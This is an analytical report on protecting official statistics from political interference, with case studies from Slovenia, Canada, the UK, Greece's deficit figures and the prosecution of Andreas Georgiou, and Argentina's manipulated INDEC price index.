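| Choice of method | Use of methodology space by ministers | Politicians decide what to count, and the office may choose badly on its own |
| Access to source data | Convenient guessing, because better records leave less to guess | The ministry that creates a record can make it wrong at the source |
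| Release calendar | None of the four; it stops ministers from delaying bad news | Ministers can time their own announcements around a known date |
| Limits on early access | Late pressure to change a figure before release | Exceptions for senior politicians often remain |

None of the rules in the table stops a government from influencing the figures indirectly. Brazil's treasury could have delayed its payments to the state banks without breaking any of them. The best defence in the texts is probably the head's control over methods, since an independent office can respond to such a delay by counting spending when it falls due, even if the treasury hasn't paid. That works only after someone has noticed the delay, and only where no treaty or budget law fixes the definition.

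Drafters find it hard to make some rules absolute, such as the rule against early access to statistics. Handbook guidance reproduced in CARICOM's *UN Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* recommends against early access, but says that governments that allow it should limit, control and publicise it.

Legal protection of professional independence can be partial. An office can control its methods completely and still have a head whom the government may dismiss at will. O'Hanlon calls professional independence binary, which is a sensible rule for a chief statistician facing a minister but doesn't describe the law very well. O'Hanlon's own list of problems includes many partial failures. For example, ministries and other bodies produce some official statistics themselves, and a line manager with no statistical role may make the statistical decisions there.

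### A dismissal without a reason

Slovenia's government tested the rule on dismissals in May 2020, when it removed the director general of the national statistical office without warning or explanation. *Independence of official statistics*, by Seljak and Nastav, follows the case through the courts. Both are Slovenian statisticians who count themselves among the defenders of the office's independence, so their account is not neutral, but the legal problem they describe is clear enough.

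Two Slovenian laws applied to the dismissal of the statistical office's director general. Under the statistics act, the government could dismiss the director general only if it established that poor organisation had caused serious disruption in the office. The civil service law let a new government replace senior officials during its first year without giving a reason. An administrative court took two and a half years to reject the director general's challenge. In October 2023 the Supreme Court held that the two laws were compatible, because the statistics act dealt with dismissal for professional reasons and the civil service law with political discretion. The case then went to the Constitutional Court, with a request to check the dismissal against EU law, and was still open when Seljak and Nastav wrote.

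EU law forbids dismissals for reasons that compromise professional independence. If national law lets a government dismiss someone without giving a reason, it is hard to show that the reason was a forbidden one. A European peer review in 2023 identified the problem and recommended that the statistical office clarify the legal status of the statistics act, but the office can't rewrite the act. Seljak and Nastav think only a revised law would help at the national level, and warn that even this might not withstand a determined government.

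From 2019 to 2022, Slovenia told the UN that its statistical legislation complied with the Fundamental Principles. Of the 61 countries or areas that Seljak and Nastav count in the 2022 data, 37 reported compliance, nine reported non-compliance and 15 had no answer available. The UK changed its answer to non-compliant that year. Countries report their own compliance, so the optimizer is also the measurer, the arrangement these rules are meant to prevent.

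Some statisticians have wanted an outside body to check compliance with the principles. A proposal for an international review board came before the UN Statistical Commission in 2024, but Seljak and Nastav report that it quickly failed because people saw it as "international policing". At its next session the Commission endorsed a board on the principles, whose role the UN Statistics Division describes as advisory.

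### Whether the office should leave the ministry

Georgiou believes that such safeguards are not enough as long as a statistical office is part of a body that makes policy. His paper *Extracting Statistical Offices from Policy Making Bodies to Buttress Official Statistical Production* distinguishes professional independence from institutional independence, which an office has if it stands outside the executive, the legislature and the courts. He compares an office with only professional independence to judges under a benevolent king, who might decide cases freely but could lose that freedom under the next king.

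He describes two risks. Pressure risk is the chance that statisticians will depart from statistical principles, either because someone outside pressures them or because they anticipate what a superior would like. Investigators won't find an order behind this self-censorship. Political attack risk is the chance that politicians will accuse statisticians of giving in to pressure, whether or not they did. An opposition politician can more convincingly call the numbers phony if they come from a minister's own department, and people who stop trusting the numbers may also stop answering surveys.

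Georgiou argues that everyday dependence on the ministry makes both risks worse. The ministry may control hiring, promotion, computers and access to already approved funds. It can force out an unwelcome statistician without a formal dismissal by cutting off the information and resources they need to work. It can also ask for an earlier or later release because the government is about to sell bonds. Georgiou says these things have happened at least once somewhere in the world, but doesn't name the places.

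The case for keeping a statistical office close to government is mostly practical. A chief statistician inside a ministry can reach the minister easily and defend the office against budget cuts or harmful legislation. Colleagues in other departments can share expertise and administrative data, and daily contact helps the office produce statistics the government needs. Georgiou argues that, in general, the law can provide these benefits without such closeness. It can guarantee access to data and meetings with ministers, and set up committees where users explain their needs. He adds that a friendly ministry's favours invite requests in return, and that discussions about which statistics to produce can turn into discussions about what they should show.

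His argument is strongest on data. With rights of access like those in the 2015 EU amendment, an office can use a ministry's records without belonging to the ministry. But legislators rewrote and strengthened those rights in 2024, which suggests that the first version was not enough. The ministry also still creates the records after the office moves. In one of Georgiou's own examples, statistical staff in a ministry calculate a correct figure, and their superiors change it before sending it to the national office. Moving those staff out of the ministry would prevent that, but it wouldn't stop an official from falsifying the files they work from.

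In Europe, the bodies that influence a figure sometimes also calculate it. Mann points out that the ECB, which governments and the public judge by inflation, does not calculate the harmonised price index it uses; Eurostat and the national offices do. But central banks compile other important figures themselves, including a benchmark for the interest rate banks pay to borrow overnight, which monetary policy strongly affects. They calculate this benchmark from actual transactions and review the method every year. Detailed data and open methods may make up for some lack of separation.

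Georgiou says that moving the statistical office out of the ministry would make interference less likely but would not rule it out, and he wants further safeguards. He does not estimate how much less likely interference would be. He also says little about accountability, though someone else has to notice when the office does its work badly if no minister answers for it.

### Canada's long-form census

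In 2010 the Canadian government cancelled the mandatory long-form census, which had required a fifth of households to answer detailed questions on subjects such as income, work and housing. A voluntary survey replaced it in 2011. The government said that the state should not threaten people with penalties for refusing to answer personal questions. The chief statistician, Munir Sheikh, resigned and said publicly that a voluntary survey could not replace a mandatory census.

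The response rate fell from about 94 percent to just under 70. The government had tried to compensate by sending the survey to more households, which reduces random error but not the bias that arises when people who refuse differ from those who answer. Statistics Canada, the national statistical office, withheld results for more than a thousand mostly small communities because the data were too poor.

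None of the four types of manipulation describes this well. The government was not trying to improve any particular figure, and statisticians processed the answers as they saw fit. Sheikh saw whether people had to answer as a question of method, while the government saw it as a question of what the state may force citizens to do, which elected politicians have a reasonable claim to decide. Even a rule like indicator 1.4 might not have settled the dispute, because a chief statistician cannot create a legal duty to answer.

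A new government restored the mandatory form for the 2016 census, and in 2017 Parliament amended the Statistics Act. The chief statistician now decides on methods and serves a fixed term, and the government can remove them only for cause. The government can override the chief statistician on methods, but it must do so openly and inform Parliament. The cabinet still sets the census questions, so a future government could drop many of them, and the amendment's main effect is to make that harder to do quietly.

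### The UK labour force survey

Britain's employment statistics became unreliable because too few households answered the survey behind them, not because of political pressure. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) estimates employment and unemployment from the Labour Force Survey. About half of the households it approached took part in the early 2010s, but fewer than one in five did by 2023. In October of that year the ONS judged the results too unreliable to publish as usual and temporarily replaced them with estimates that drew on tax and benefit records. The Bank of England was setting interest rates at the time without a dependable measure of how many people had jobs.

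Robert Devereux, a former senior civil servant, reviewed the ONS in 2025 at the request of the government and the UK Statistics Authority. He attributed most of the problems with its core economic statistics to the office's own performance. Senior leaders had favoured new projects over maintaining existing surveys, planned and budgeted poorly, and been reluctant to hear bad news from staff. Survey response rates are falling in many countries, so better management might not have saved the survey, but it could have dealt with the decline sooner.

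By the standards of the codes, the ONS was well protected. It worked outside any ministry, controlled its methods and had stopped giving ministers early access to its figures. These protections did not help keep households answering its surveys. They also left the correction of its priorities largely to the office's leaders and the board above them, who had been slow to act.

Devereux recommended separating the job of National Statistician from that of running the organisation. O'Hanlon sees a similar conflict in the code's requirement that heads of statistical offices be top-level public servants. The seniority that lets them stand up to ministers also gives them a large organisation to manage, which a good statistician may not do well.

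## The Greek deficit figures and the prosecution of Andreas Georgiou

EU member states are supposed to keep their annual government deficits at or below 3 percent of GDP, and countries must meet this limit before they can adopt the euro. Each government reports its deficit to Eurostat twice a year. In Greece, the National Statistical Service compiled these reports until 2010. It was part of the finance ministry, which also had to keep the deficit under the limit, and it got much of its data from the ministry's own accounting office.

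Aragão and Linsi reviewed studies of many countries and list three circumstances that seem to prompt governments to manipulate their figures: a hard target imposed from outside, an approaching election and financial trouble. Greece had all three in 2009, but its figures were wrong well before then.

### The 2004 revisions

In March 2004 Greece reported a deficit of 1.7 percent of GDP for 2003. The centre-right New Democracy party defeated the socialist PASOK in an election that month, and the new government audited its predecessor's accounts. By September the figure for 2003 had risen to 4.6 percent. In November Eurostat published a report on the revisions and extended them back to 1997. The deficit for 1999, the year the EU had used to assess Greece's application to join the euro, rose from 1.8 to 3.4 percent.

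Military spending was one of the main causes of the understated deficits. Greece was supposed to count military equipment as spending when it arrived, but the statistical service had little information about deliveries, so weapons bought with borrowed money hardly appeared in the deficit. The borrowing did appear in the public debt, which grew faster than the reported deficits could explain. This gave outsiders a clue that some spending was missing from the deficit figures.

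The other main cause was that the statistical service had greatly overstated the surpluses of the social security funds. The deficit that counts toward the EU limit covers central government, local authorities and social security together, so a surplus in the pension and health funds offsets a deficit in the ministries.

When it corrected the figures, the new government also began to count weapons when it paid for them instead of when they arrived. This moved spending from later years, when much of the equipment would be delivered, into years when its opponents had been in power. PASOK objected, and in 2006 Eurostat told all member states to count military equipment on delivery. The earlier figures had certainly been too low, but the choice of method also gave the new government some control over how bad its predecessor's record looked.

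Eurostat could question the figures and publish reservations about them, but it had no power to audit the accounts behind them. The European Commission asked for stronger powers in 2005, but the member governments gave it much less than it wanted. The Commission later counted five times that Eurostat had expressed reservations about Greek data between 2004 and 2009. Although these doubts were public, lenders charged Greece only slightly more interest than Germany until 2008.

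### How 2 percent became 15.4

The deficit for 2009 is the best-known case. The figures usually quoted for it are these:

| Date | Deficit for 2009, percent of GDP | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| December 2008 | 2 | Forecast in the government's budget |
| Mid-2009 | 6 | Revised forecast by the same government |
| October 2009 | 12.7 | Estimate by a new government |
| April 2010 | 13.6 | First result for the whole year, which Eurostat published with a reservation |
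| Autumn 2010 | 15.4 | Revised result, which Eurostat published without a reservation |

PASOK won an early election on 4 October 2009, between the second and third rows. (Its formal report to Eurostat that month gave 12.5 percent, and the 12.7 comes from the budget that soon followed.)

The top three rows are forecasts or estimates made before the year was over, so they could be wrong without being false statistics, though people often present the whole series as the exposure of a lie. Some of the increase came from lost revenue, because the economy shrank and the government collected less tax than it had planned. Some came from unbudgeted spending in an election year. Some came from debts that nobody had added up properly, such as the large sums public hospitals owed their suppliers. And some came from false reporting, where officials passed on a figure that they knew or should have known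 was wrong.

It is hard to say how much each cause contributed to the 13.4 points. The 2008 figures are a cleaner test of the reporting, because that year had ended before Greece first reported its deficit. In April 2009 Greece reported 5.0 percent. The new government revised this to 7.7 in October, and by November 2010 the figure was 9.4. Neither the recession nor the overspending of 2009 could have changed the 2008 deficit, so the 4.4-point increase must come from bad records, false reports or changes of method. It also explains part of the error for 2009, because a finance ministry that thinks it is starting from a deficit of 5 percent when the deficit is really 9 will miss its target by several points even if everything else goes to plan.

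The European Commission reported in January 2010 that Greek authorities had submitted incorrect data in 2009. It found weak methods and poor procedures in the statistical service and the ministry's accounting office. It also criticised how the institutions worked together. Responsibilities were unclear and officials often had no written instructions or documentation, which left the figures open to political pressure and the electoral cycle.

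Aragão and Linsi put more weight on ignorance, and regard most of what happened in Greece as convenient guessing.

The two accounts are easier to reconcile than they look. If nobody records who estimated a pension surplus, or from what, an investigator can't tell afterwards whether the person was lying or guessing. But honest ignorance alone does not fit the record very well. Honest errors should sometimes overstate the deficit, and the big Greek revisions in 2004, in 2009 and twice in 2010 all showed that it had been understated. Guesses that favoured a lower deficit would produce this pattern without anyone giving an order. They would not explain the currency swaps that Greece arranged with Goldman Sachs in 2001, which are closer to indirect means. The swaps used artificial exchange rates and worked like a loan, but lowered the reported debt.

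A law against political instructions would have done little to help the statistical office, which did not know what the hospitals owed. The office needed records, and the authority to demand them, at least as much as it needed independence from the minister.

### A new authority and a new head

In March 2010 the Greek parliament replaced the old service with the Hellenic Statistical Authority (ELSTAT), which was separate from the finance ministry and answered to parliament. In May Greece received its first rescue loans from the other euro countries and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in return for deep spending cuts. Georgiou, a Greek economist who had worked on statistics at the IMF, became ELSTAT's president in August.

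In November 2010 Georgiou sent Eurostat revised deficit and debt figures for 2006 to 2009, including the 15.4 percent. The figures rose partly because ELSTAT now counted several loss-making public enterprises as part of the government. Under European rules, a state-owned enterprise belonged to the government sector if its sales covered less than half of its production costs, and its losses then added to the deficit. Greece had left out enterprises that should have been included under this rule. ELSTAT also lowered the estimated surplus of the social security funds again and added the swaps to the debt.

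Georgiou contributed less to the revision than his fame suggests. The deficit figure had already risen from 2 to 13.6 percent before he arrived, and he added the last 1.8 points. Even sympathetic accounts obscure this. *Δικαιώθηκε μετά από 15 χρόνια ο άνθρωπος που «έσπασε» το απόστημα* (bankingnews.gr, 2026), which celebrates his acquittal, says that the true size of the debt he revealed set off the crisis. By then the crisis was a year old, and the first loans had been agreed six months earlier.

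### The charge that he inflated the deficit

Georgiou's accusers claimed that he had deliberately inflated the new deficit figure. Some came from inside ELSTAT, including Zoe Georganta, an econometrician on its board. In 2011 she said publicly that the office had exaggerated the deficit under pressure from Eurostat, and she disputed the decision to count the public enterprises. Xafa (2025), in *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou*, writes that his political accusers went further, believing he had colluded with the lenders to justify harsher austerity. Xafa is a former member of the IMF's staff and executive board and a firm supporter of Georgiou, but the politicians' remarks were public. In December 2014 Alexis Tsipras, the leader of the left-wing Syriza party and soon to be prime minister, asked why ELSTAT had "really" inflated the deficit. New Democracy,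 on the other side of Greek politics, had made a similar accusation.

The claim that the deficit was fabricated suited both parties. The party that governed until October 2009 could use it to deny having ruined the public finances, and the party that wanted to cancel the loan agreements could say the agreements rested on a fraud.

A figure from November 2010 can't have caused a loan agreement signed that May. Georgiou's accusers could still argue that it led to harsher terms afterwards. But in April, four months before Georgiou took office, Eurostat had already explained its reservation about the 13.6 percent figure, naming the social security surplus, the classification of public bodies and the swaps, which were the items he then corrected.

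The accusers have a fair point about the size of the revision. In April Eurostat expected the deficit to change by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points of GDP, but it changed by 1.8. It was reasonable to ask why, but this was an accounting question, and Eurostat answered it by accepting the figures without reservation. According to Xafa, successive Greek governments also accepted them, and the country still uses the same methodology. A fabricated figure would have been hard to keep using through several changes of government, three of which brought in parties that had attacked it.

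Prosecutors opened a criminal investigation in September 2011 and brought charges in 2013. The most serious was "false certification", for presenting an inflated deficit at the expense of the state. Georgiou never stood trial on that charge because panels of appeal judges repeatedly ruled that there was no case to try, but the case continued for years. The first ruling came in 2015, and the Supreme Court overturned it in the summer of 2016.

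In their second ruling, in 2017, the appeal judges decided, with one member dissenting, that neither Georgiou nor two other ELSTAT employees should be indicted, according to Greek Reporter. Tsiliopoulos, in *Chief prosecutor seeks reversal of ruling acquitting former ELSTAT chief*, reports that the Supreme Court prosecutor, Xeni Dimitriou, then asked the court to reverse this ruling too, on legal grounds including a lack of reasoning. The appeal judges cleared him a third time in 2019, and this charge seems to have ended there.

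Eurostat's approval did not settle the matter in Greece, partly because Georgiou was accused of plotting with the lenders. He had worked for the IMF, and Eurostat is part of the European Commission, which negotiated the loan terms together with the IMF and the European Central Bank. Eurostat's endorsement therefore did not reassure people who believed the accusation. Eurostat also had a reputation to repair after years of publishing Greek figures that turned out to be wrong. None of this makes Georgiou's figures doubtful, but an outside check only convinces people who think the checker has no stake in the answer. An audit by a body with no part in the loans might have persuaded more people, though probably not the politicians who relied on the accusation.

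### The vote that Georgiou did not hold

The courts eventually convicted Georgiou over a procedural matter. In 2010, members of ELSTAT's board demanded a vote on the revised figures before they went to Eurostat. Georgiou refused and sent the figures on his own authority.

Georgiou's defence rested on the European Statistics Code of Practice, which gives the head of a statistical authority sole responsibility for methods and releases. The heads of other national statistical institutes, including those of Austria, Finland, France, Ireland and Italy, supported his interpretation of the code, according to Amstat News (2023), the magazine of the American Statistical Association.

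The board had some case for being able to stop publication, since a single official was about to release a figure with enormous consequences and some members thought it was wrong. A board can usefully examine methods, ask for the calculations and publish its objections. But it shouldn't settle the figure by vote, because the amount the hospitals owe doesn't change if four of seven members think a deficit of 14 percent would be more prudent than 15.4.

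The case went through the courts as follows:

| Date | Step in the breach-of-duty case |
|---|---|
| December 2016 | A three-member court acquits Georgiou |
| 2017 | An appeal court tries him again and gives him a suspended two-year sentence |
| 2018 | The Supreme Court upholds the conviction |
| March 2023 | The European Court of Human Rights finds that his trial was unfair |
| 2025 | The Supreme Court reopens the case and hears it on 19 September |
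| 2026 | The Supreme Court annuls the conviction |

At the first trial, Georgiou also faced charges of keeping his IMF post for a few months after he started at ELSTAT and of not convening the board. The judges rejected every charge after a five-hour hearing, according to Greek Reporter's *Former ELSTAT chief Georgiou acquitted for criminal breach of duty* (2016). Amstat News' *Georgiou Requests Reopening of 'Violation of Duty' Case* recounts that several investigating judges and prosecutors had proposed dropping the charges before the trial, but their superiors overruled them each time.

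Georgiou's supporters exaggerate a little when they call his second trial double jeopardy, since prosecutors in many European countries may appeal against an acquittal, although Xafa says that such appeals very rarely happen in this form. The appeal court convicted him only for failing to put the figures to a vote.

The European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously for Georgiou, but on a narrow point. He had asked the Greek courts to refer the meaning of the code to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has final authority on EU law. They did not, and the Supreme Court gave no reasons for refusing. The human rights court held that this made the trial unfair. It did not decide whether a statistical office's board may vote on a deficit. In a statement printed in Kathimerini's *Γεωργίου*, Georgiou stressed that the unanswered question concerned the rule that protects official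 figures from political interference. He added that he had not asked the court for financial compensation and wanted only to clear his name.

The Greek government challenged the judgment in June 2023 and withdrew the challenge in July. Georgiou then asked the Supreme Court to reopen the case, and the court agreed two years later. In August 2025, the International Statistical Institute (ISI 2025) welcomed the decision and hoped for a full acquittal. The American Statistical Association (2025) urged the court to end what it called 14 years of legal persecution. At the hearing, according to Xafa, a deputy prosecutor of the Supreme Court said the 2017 court had misinterpreted the code. He proposed annulling the conviction and ending the prosecution without a new trial.

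The court annulled it after most of another year. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026) reported the outcome on 14 September 2026. *Τέλος σε έναν δικαστικό εφιάλτη* (2026), a column in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea, identifies the ruling as decision 922/2026, issued about a month earlier, and says the judges found that the 2017 court had wrongly interpreted and applied the law. They accepted that Georgiou had followed the code, as Greek law required him to. The column is openly partisan and blames the whole affair on the Greek right's influence over the judiciary without offering evidence, but its account of the ruling agrees with what the deputy prosecutor had proposed.

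Greece's highest court now interprets the code as Georgiou did in November 2010. The decision came almost sixteen years after he sent the figures and eleven years after he left ELSTAT. It removes the only lasting criminal conviction against him and gives the next head of ELSTAT a precedent to rely on.

### True statements as slander

In a separate set of cases, a colleague sued Georgiou over public comments about the deficit and debt figures that Eurostat could not validate, and also prompted a criminal case. The colleague had directed the old service's national accounts division from 2006 to 2010 and had been responsible for those figures.

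Under the Greek offence of simple slander, a person can be at fault for saying something true that damages someone else's honour and reputation, as the American Statistical Association's *Greek Statistician Found Liable for Slander, Continues to Face Persecution* (2021) explains. In 2016 a criminal court convicted Georgiou of simple slander and gave him a suspended one-year sentence. An appeal court upheld the ruling in March 2017. The Supreme Court later annulled the conviction on technical grounds and ordered a new trial, according to the association's *Tentative Justice Won for Greece’s Georgiou* (2021). The association also finds it ironic that nobody brought slander charges against the people who had spent years accusing Georgiou of fraud.

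The civil suit lasted longer. A court found against him in August 2017 and an appeal court agreed in January 2021, but the Supreme Court annulled that decision in May 2023. Either side could still ask the appeal court to hear the suit again, and the plaintiff potentially had until 2041 to do so, according to Amstat News' *Greek Government Withdraws Challenge, Removing Obstacle for Georgiou* (2023). Georgiou planned to ask for the hearing himself rather than wait. It is unclear whether the suit is still open, and the Ta Nea column on his acquittal doesn't mention it.

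These cases concern a statistician's ordinary work, though they may look like a private quarrel. The UN principles allow agencies to comment when someone misuses their figures. An office that corrects a false figure also has to explain what was wrong with it, and the explanation almost inevitably reflects on whoever produced it.

### Why the safeguards did not reach him

The rules that protect a statistical office worked quite well for Georgiou's figures. He served his full term, from August 2010 to August 2015. He chose the method and published the result, and no later government reversed it. If independence is meant only to produce a correct deficit figure, Greece achieved that within months of creating ELSTAT.

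The rules did much less for Georgiou, because they deal mostly with what ministers may do to an office before publication or how they may remove its head. The harm to him came afterwards, through the courts. Prosecutors and judges are also supposed to be independent of ministers, which made the problem harder to solve. Xafa writes that when the EU and the IMF asked Greek governments to support him publicly, the governments replied that the separation of powers prevented them from commenting on pending cases. She calls this an excuse, and thinks they could at least have said that his figures were right. She has a point, since a government can defend a statistic without telling a judge what to do. But it could not have stopped the prosecutions to protect the statistical office without violating the independence of the courts.

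Eurostat's validation was relevant only to the charge of inflating the deficit, and on that charge the appeal judges sided with Georgiou every time. He was convicted for not holding a vote and for making damaging statements. The accuracy of the figures was no defence to either accusation, so an honest statistician could be punished without anyone showing that his measurements were wrong.

The affair may have made other statisticians more cautious. Tirole's model suggests that it should, because a threat works best when nobody has to carry it out, and a chief statistician who has read about Georgiou does not need an explicit threat. Nobody has measured this effect, and it would be hard to measure because a figure that an official quietly adjusted out of fear looks like any other estimate.

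Some of the dispute was avoidable. The Greek law of 2010 could have said plainly that the board had no vote on the figures. The EU put the sole responsibility of agency heads into binding law only in 2015, too late for a decision taken in 2010. The Greek courts could also have referred the question of what the code meant to the EU's Court of Justice as soon as Georgiou requested it. Such a ruling usually takes less than two years, while the Greek courts took eight years from the final conviction to reach an answer themselves.

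## The Argentine inflation index, 2006 to 2026

Argentina's inflation figures became unreliable after the government took away its statisticians' independence, whereas Greece gave its statisticians more independence after their figures had failed. Argentina's national statistics institute, INDEC, had a working consumer price index in 2006, but politicians took control of it in 2007 by replacing the official who ran it. INDEC later rebuilt the index, but in February 2026 a different government stopped the institute from introducing an updated version.

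### Why a low figure paid

After defaulting on its debt in 2001, Argentina offered its creditors new bonds in pesos. To protect the creditors from inflation, it tied the bonds to INDEC's index of consumer prices in Greater Buenos Aires, which was also the headline measure of inflation. Aragão and Linsi report that 39 percent of the public debt was tied to this index by 2007. President Néstor Kirchner's government also faced an election that year and wanted voters to worry less about rising prices.

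Suppose prices rise by 20 percent in a year but the index shows 10. On an inflation-indexed bond of 100 pesos, the government then owes 110 instead of 120, and the creditor loses about 8 percent of the bond's real value. If this happens five years in a row, the loss is about 35 percent. Argentina's motive therefore differed from Greece's. Greece's false deficit figures misled its lenders, whereas a false index directly reduced what Argentina's government had to pay.

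### Eight months of refusals

Guillermo Moreno, Kirchner's secretary of domestic trade, led the effort. In May 2006 he asked INDEC's technicians for a meeting, supposedly to learn how they measured inflation. There he pressed Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index, to tell him which products her staff priced and the addresses of the shops they visited.

Aragão and Linsi presume that he wanted to pressure those shops to hold their prices down. This would have manipulated the index indirectly, because prices in the sampled shops would no longer have resembled those in the rest of the country. Bevacqua and her team refused to give him the list, and the confidentiality rules in Argentina's 1968 statistics law supported their refusal.

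Over the following months Moreno sent some of his own staff to watch INDEC produce the index. He questioned individual prices and repeatedly suggested changes. Bevacqua told Aragão and Linsi that the requests and threats became daily. She is the main witness to these months and has an obvious interest in how people remember them, but an official investigation in 2007 supported much of her account.

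INDEC's procedures made the index hard to manipulate. Many people handled the prices, so Moreno would have had to coerce a considerable number of them. Staff had to cross-check every entry in a secure computer system, and outsiders could see enough of the process to notice interference. The calculation was also complex, and Bevacqua said that getting a chosen headline figure by changing individual prices was "a very challenging, near-elusive task". Moreno then tried to change the method itself, which he called "unpatriotic" and in need of improvement, but the staff refused again.

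At the end of January 2007, the prices of lettuce and prepaid phone cards moved unexpectedly, which affected how INDEC should measure that month's inflation. The government used the occasion to push Bevacqua out and replace her with Beatriz Paglieri, a loyalist. The confidentiality law had not changed, but Paglieri, unlike Bevacqua, did not want to resist the government. The safeguards had held for about eight months before the government used its power over appointments to overcome them.

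European rules on hiring and dismissing agency heads would not have covered Bevacqua, because she ran one department of INDEC and not the whole institute. They might still have helped her indirectly, because they have the head of an office manage its staff, so Moreno would first have needed a head willing to remove her.

### From small changes to false prices

Paglieri's team began with changes that could pass for technical ones. It switched to a type of health insurance plan whose price varied less. It stopped surveying hotels and took their prices from the government's tourism secretariat. It left out certain foods if their prices had moved "abnormally". A statistician could perhaps have defended each change separately. Together they lowered the index somewhat, but not enough.

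The team then began to exclude every price that had risen by more than 15 percent. It replaced most of these with prices that the secretary of commerce had agreed with associations of producers or distributors. The effect on an index can be large. For example, if nine of ten equally weighted products rise by 1 percent and the tenth rises by 20 percent, the average increase is 2.9 percent. Replacing the 20 percent with an agreed increase of 3 percent lowers the average to 1.2 percent.

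By then the government was supplying some of the prices people used to judge it. Provincial and online price indices, which INDEC did not control, showed the gap between the official figure and what people paid.

Aragão and Linsi show that Moreno started with indirect means, changed the statistical methods when those failed, and came close to outright manipulation only when the changes also proved too weak. Public distrust grew once he used the blunter tactics.

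The manipulation still achieved part of its purpose. By the end of 2013, when Moreno left office, the government had repaid a large share of the indexed debt on favourable terms. But people in Argentina increasingly used other measures to adjust prices, and INDEC's other statistics lost credibility along with the index.

### Fines, a censure and a rebuilt index

After the government took control of the official index, it penalized people who published different estimates. In 2011 Moreno's secretariat fined several private consultancies 500,000 pesos each for their inflation estimates, under a fair-trading law that covers misleading advertising. It also fined Bevacqua, who was by then producing her own estimates, and she faced criminal charges. *Argentina’s 5 straight months of surging inflation undercount the severity, economists say* (Debre, 2026) describes the fines and threats of prosecution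 as an attempt to muzzle independent forecasts.

The fines didn't work very well. Opposition members of Congress, protected by parliamentary immunity, collected the private estimates and announced the average each month. They protected the firms by not saying which one had supplied each estimate. Courts later annulled some of the fines.

In February 2013 the IMF censured Argentina for failing to provide accurate data, the first time it had censured any member for this. Argentina introduced a new index in 2014, but the IMF didn't lift the censure until November 2016, after Argentina had changed governments. The censure came six years after Bevacqua's removal, and by then the government had already gained much of what it wanted from the indexed bonds.

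Mauricio Macri became president in December 2015 and put the economist Jorge Todesca in charge of INDEC. The institute suspended its price index for several months to rebuild it, and resumed publication in June 2016. Bevacqua returned as technical director but left within weeks after disagreeing with Todesca, who wanted the work finished sooner.

### The case against Moreno

The criminal case began with a complaint in February 2007. On 7 August 2024, a court convicted Moreno and Paglieri of abuse of authority and of destroying public records or making them unusable. The judges gave them three-year suspended sentences and banned them from public office for six years. According to La Nación's *Un fallo judicial benefició a Guillermo Moreno*, the convictions concerned the index in the second half of 2007. The federal criminal appeal court upheld the convictions in May 2025.

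The convictions may still be overturned because the trial took so long. The time limit for these offences is four years, and more than five passed between the summons to trial in May 2019 and the verdict. But Argentine law suspends the time limit for everyone accused in a case while any of them holds public office. The trial court applied this rule because Marcela Filia, a defendant it acquitted, was still working at INDEC.

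On 1 July 2026 the appeal court, with different judges on the panel, rejected that reasoning two to one. The majority held that a public job pauses the limitation period only if it gives the holder some power to obstruct the case. The trial court had not examined whether Filia had such power, and had found her role at INDEC unclear when it acquitted her. Diario Huarpe's *Casación anuló un fallo clave en la causa del Indec* explains that the trial court must now examine her actual duties. If she could not have influenced the investigation, the prosecution is out of time and the convictions lapse.

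The appeal court then refused to let the prosecutor, Mario Villar, take the question further, according to La Nación's *Mandan a un tribunal oral a revisar si corresponde anular la condena*. Villar complained directly to the Supreme Court and asked it to reverse the ruling. This complaint is the latest known step, and Infobae's *Caso INDEC* (2026) described it on 25 September. Moreno has two other convictions that are final, but neither concerns the index, according to Minuto Uno's *Casación consideró que una causa contra Guillermo Moreno prescribió*. One was for spending public money on political banners and balloons, and the other was for threatening shareholders at a company meeting.

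Argentine courts took about seventeen years to convict the officials who manipulated the index, and they may still overturn the convictions. In Greece, Georgiou's conviction became final about eight years after he published a deficit figure that Eurostat accepted.

### The index that INDEC did not publish

Marco Lavagna became head of INDEC at the end of 2019, under a Peronist government, and stayed when the libertarian Javier Milei became president in December 2023. Annual inflation then fell from 211.4 percent in 2023 to 31.5 percent in 2025. The Buenos Aires Times article *Government denies interference after INDEC chief’s departure* (2026) calls this fall the government's major achievement since taking office, and notes that keeping Lavagna, whom people saw as an opposition ally, made the figures more believable.

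The index was badly out of date. A price index weights each category of goods and services by its share of household spending, so a rise in rent counts for more than a rise in the price of salt. INDEC still took its weights from a 2004/05 survey. (The index's base, December 2016, is only the month whose price level is set to 100.) The basket included fax machines and video rentals but no streaming services. A 2003 International Labour Organization resolution recommends revising the weights at least every five years.

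INDEC had finished a replacement index based on a 2017/18 household spending survey. It planned to publish the first result on 10 February 2026, with the inflation figure for January. Argentina had also agreed with the IMF to introduce a new index in December 2025.

Lavagna resigned on 2 February. The same day the economy minister, Luis Caputo, said that INDEC would keep the old index until "the disinflation process is fully consolidated", and that Lavagna had left because of this decision. Caputo replaced him with Pedro Lines, INDEC's technical director since 2018. Frozen salaries had also caused unrest among the staff. The Buenos Aires Herald's *Argentina’s INDEC head steps down amid controversy over new inflation index* reports that the director responsible for consumer prices had resigned the previous year.

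Before Lavagna resigned, critics had accused him of delaying the new index until after the 2025 congressional elections, which would have suited the government. Some reactions to his resignation overstated what the government had done. The American Statistical Association's *LinkedIn post on Argentina CPI situation* (2026) said that the government was delaying the release of the consumer price index, but the government had postponed only the new version, and INDEC published January's figure on the planned date using the old one.

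The dispute is over which of two methods INDEC should use and who should decide. INDEC had chosen one and announced a date for the change, but a minister overruled it. Nobody has shown that INDEC invented a price or miscalculated the old index in this case. Under the European code, Lavagna would have decided both the method and the timing. In Argentina, the institute belongs to the economy ministry, and the government appoints its head.

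### The minister's reasons

Caputo said that he and the president had always wanted to wait until inflation was under control before changing the index. In May 2025 he had expected inflation to be under control by January 2026, but he blamed a "political attack" before the elections for the delay. He also said that Lavagna had already announced a date and felt bound by it.

He also argued that a change would confuse people, because if inflation fell just after INDEC switched to the new index, critics could attribute the fall to the new method instead of the government's policy. He said the choice made almost no difference. La Nación's *El Gobierno descarta cambios en el Indec a pesar de las críticas* (2026) quotes him as saying that the new index came out "un poquito más abajo" (a little lower) in both December and January.

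If that is true, the government gave up two slightly better figures by keeping the old index, which is some evidence against the simplest accusation. The worry about confusion is also reasonable, but INDEC could have addressed it by publishing both indices for a year, so that anyone could see how much of a fall in inflation came from the change in method.

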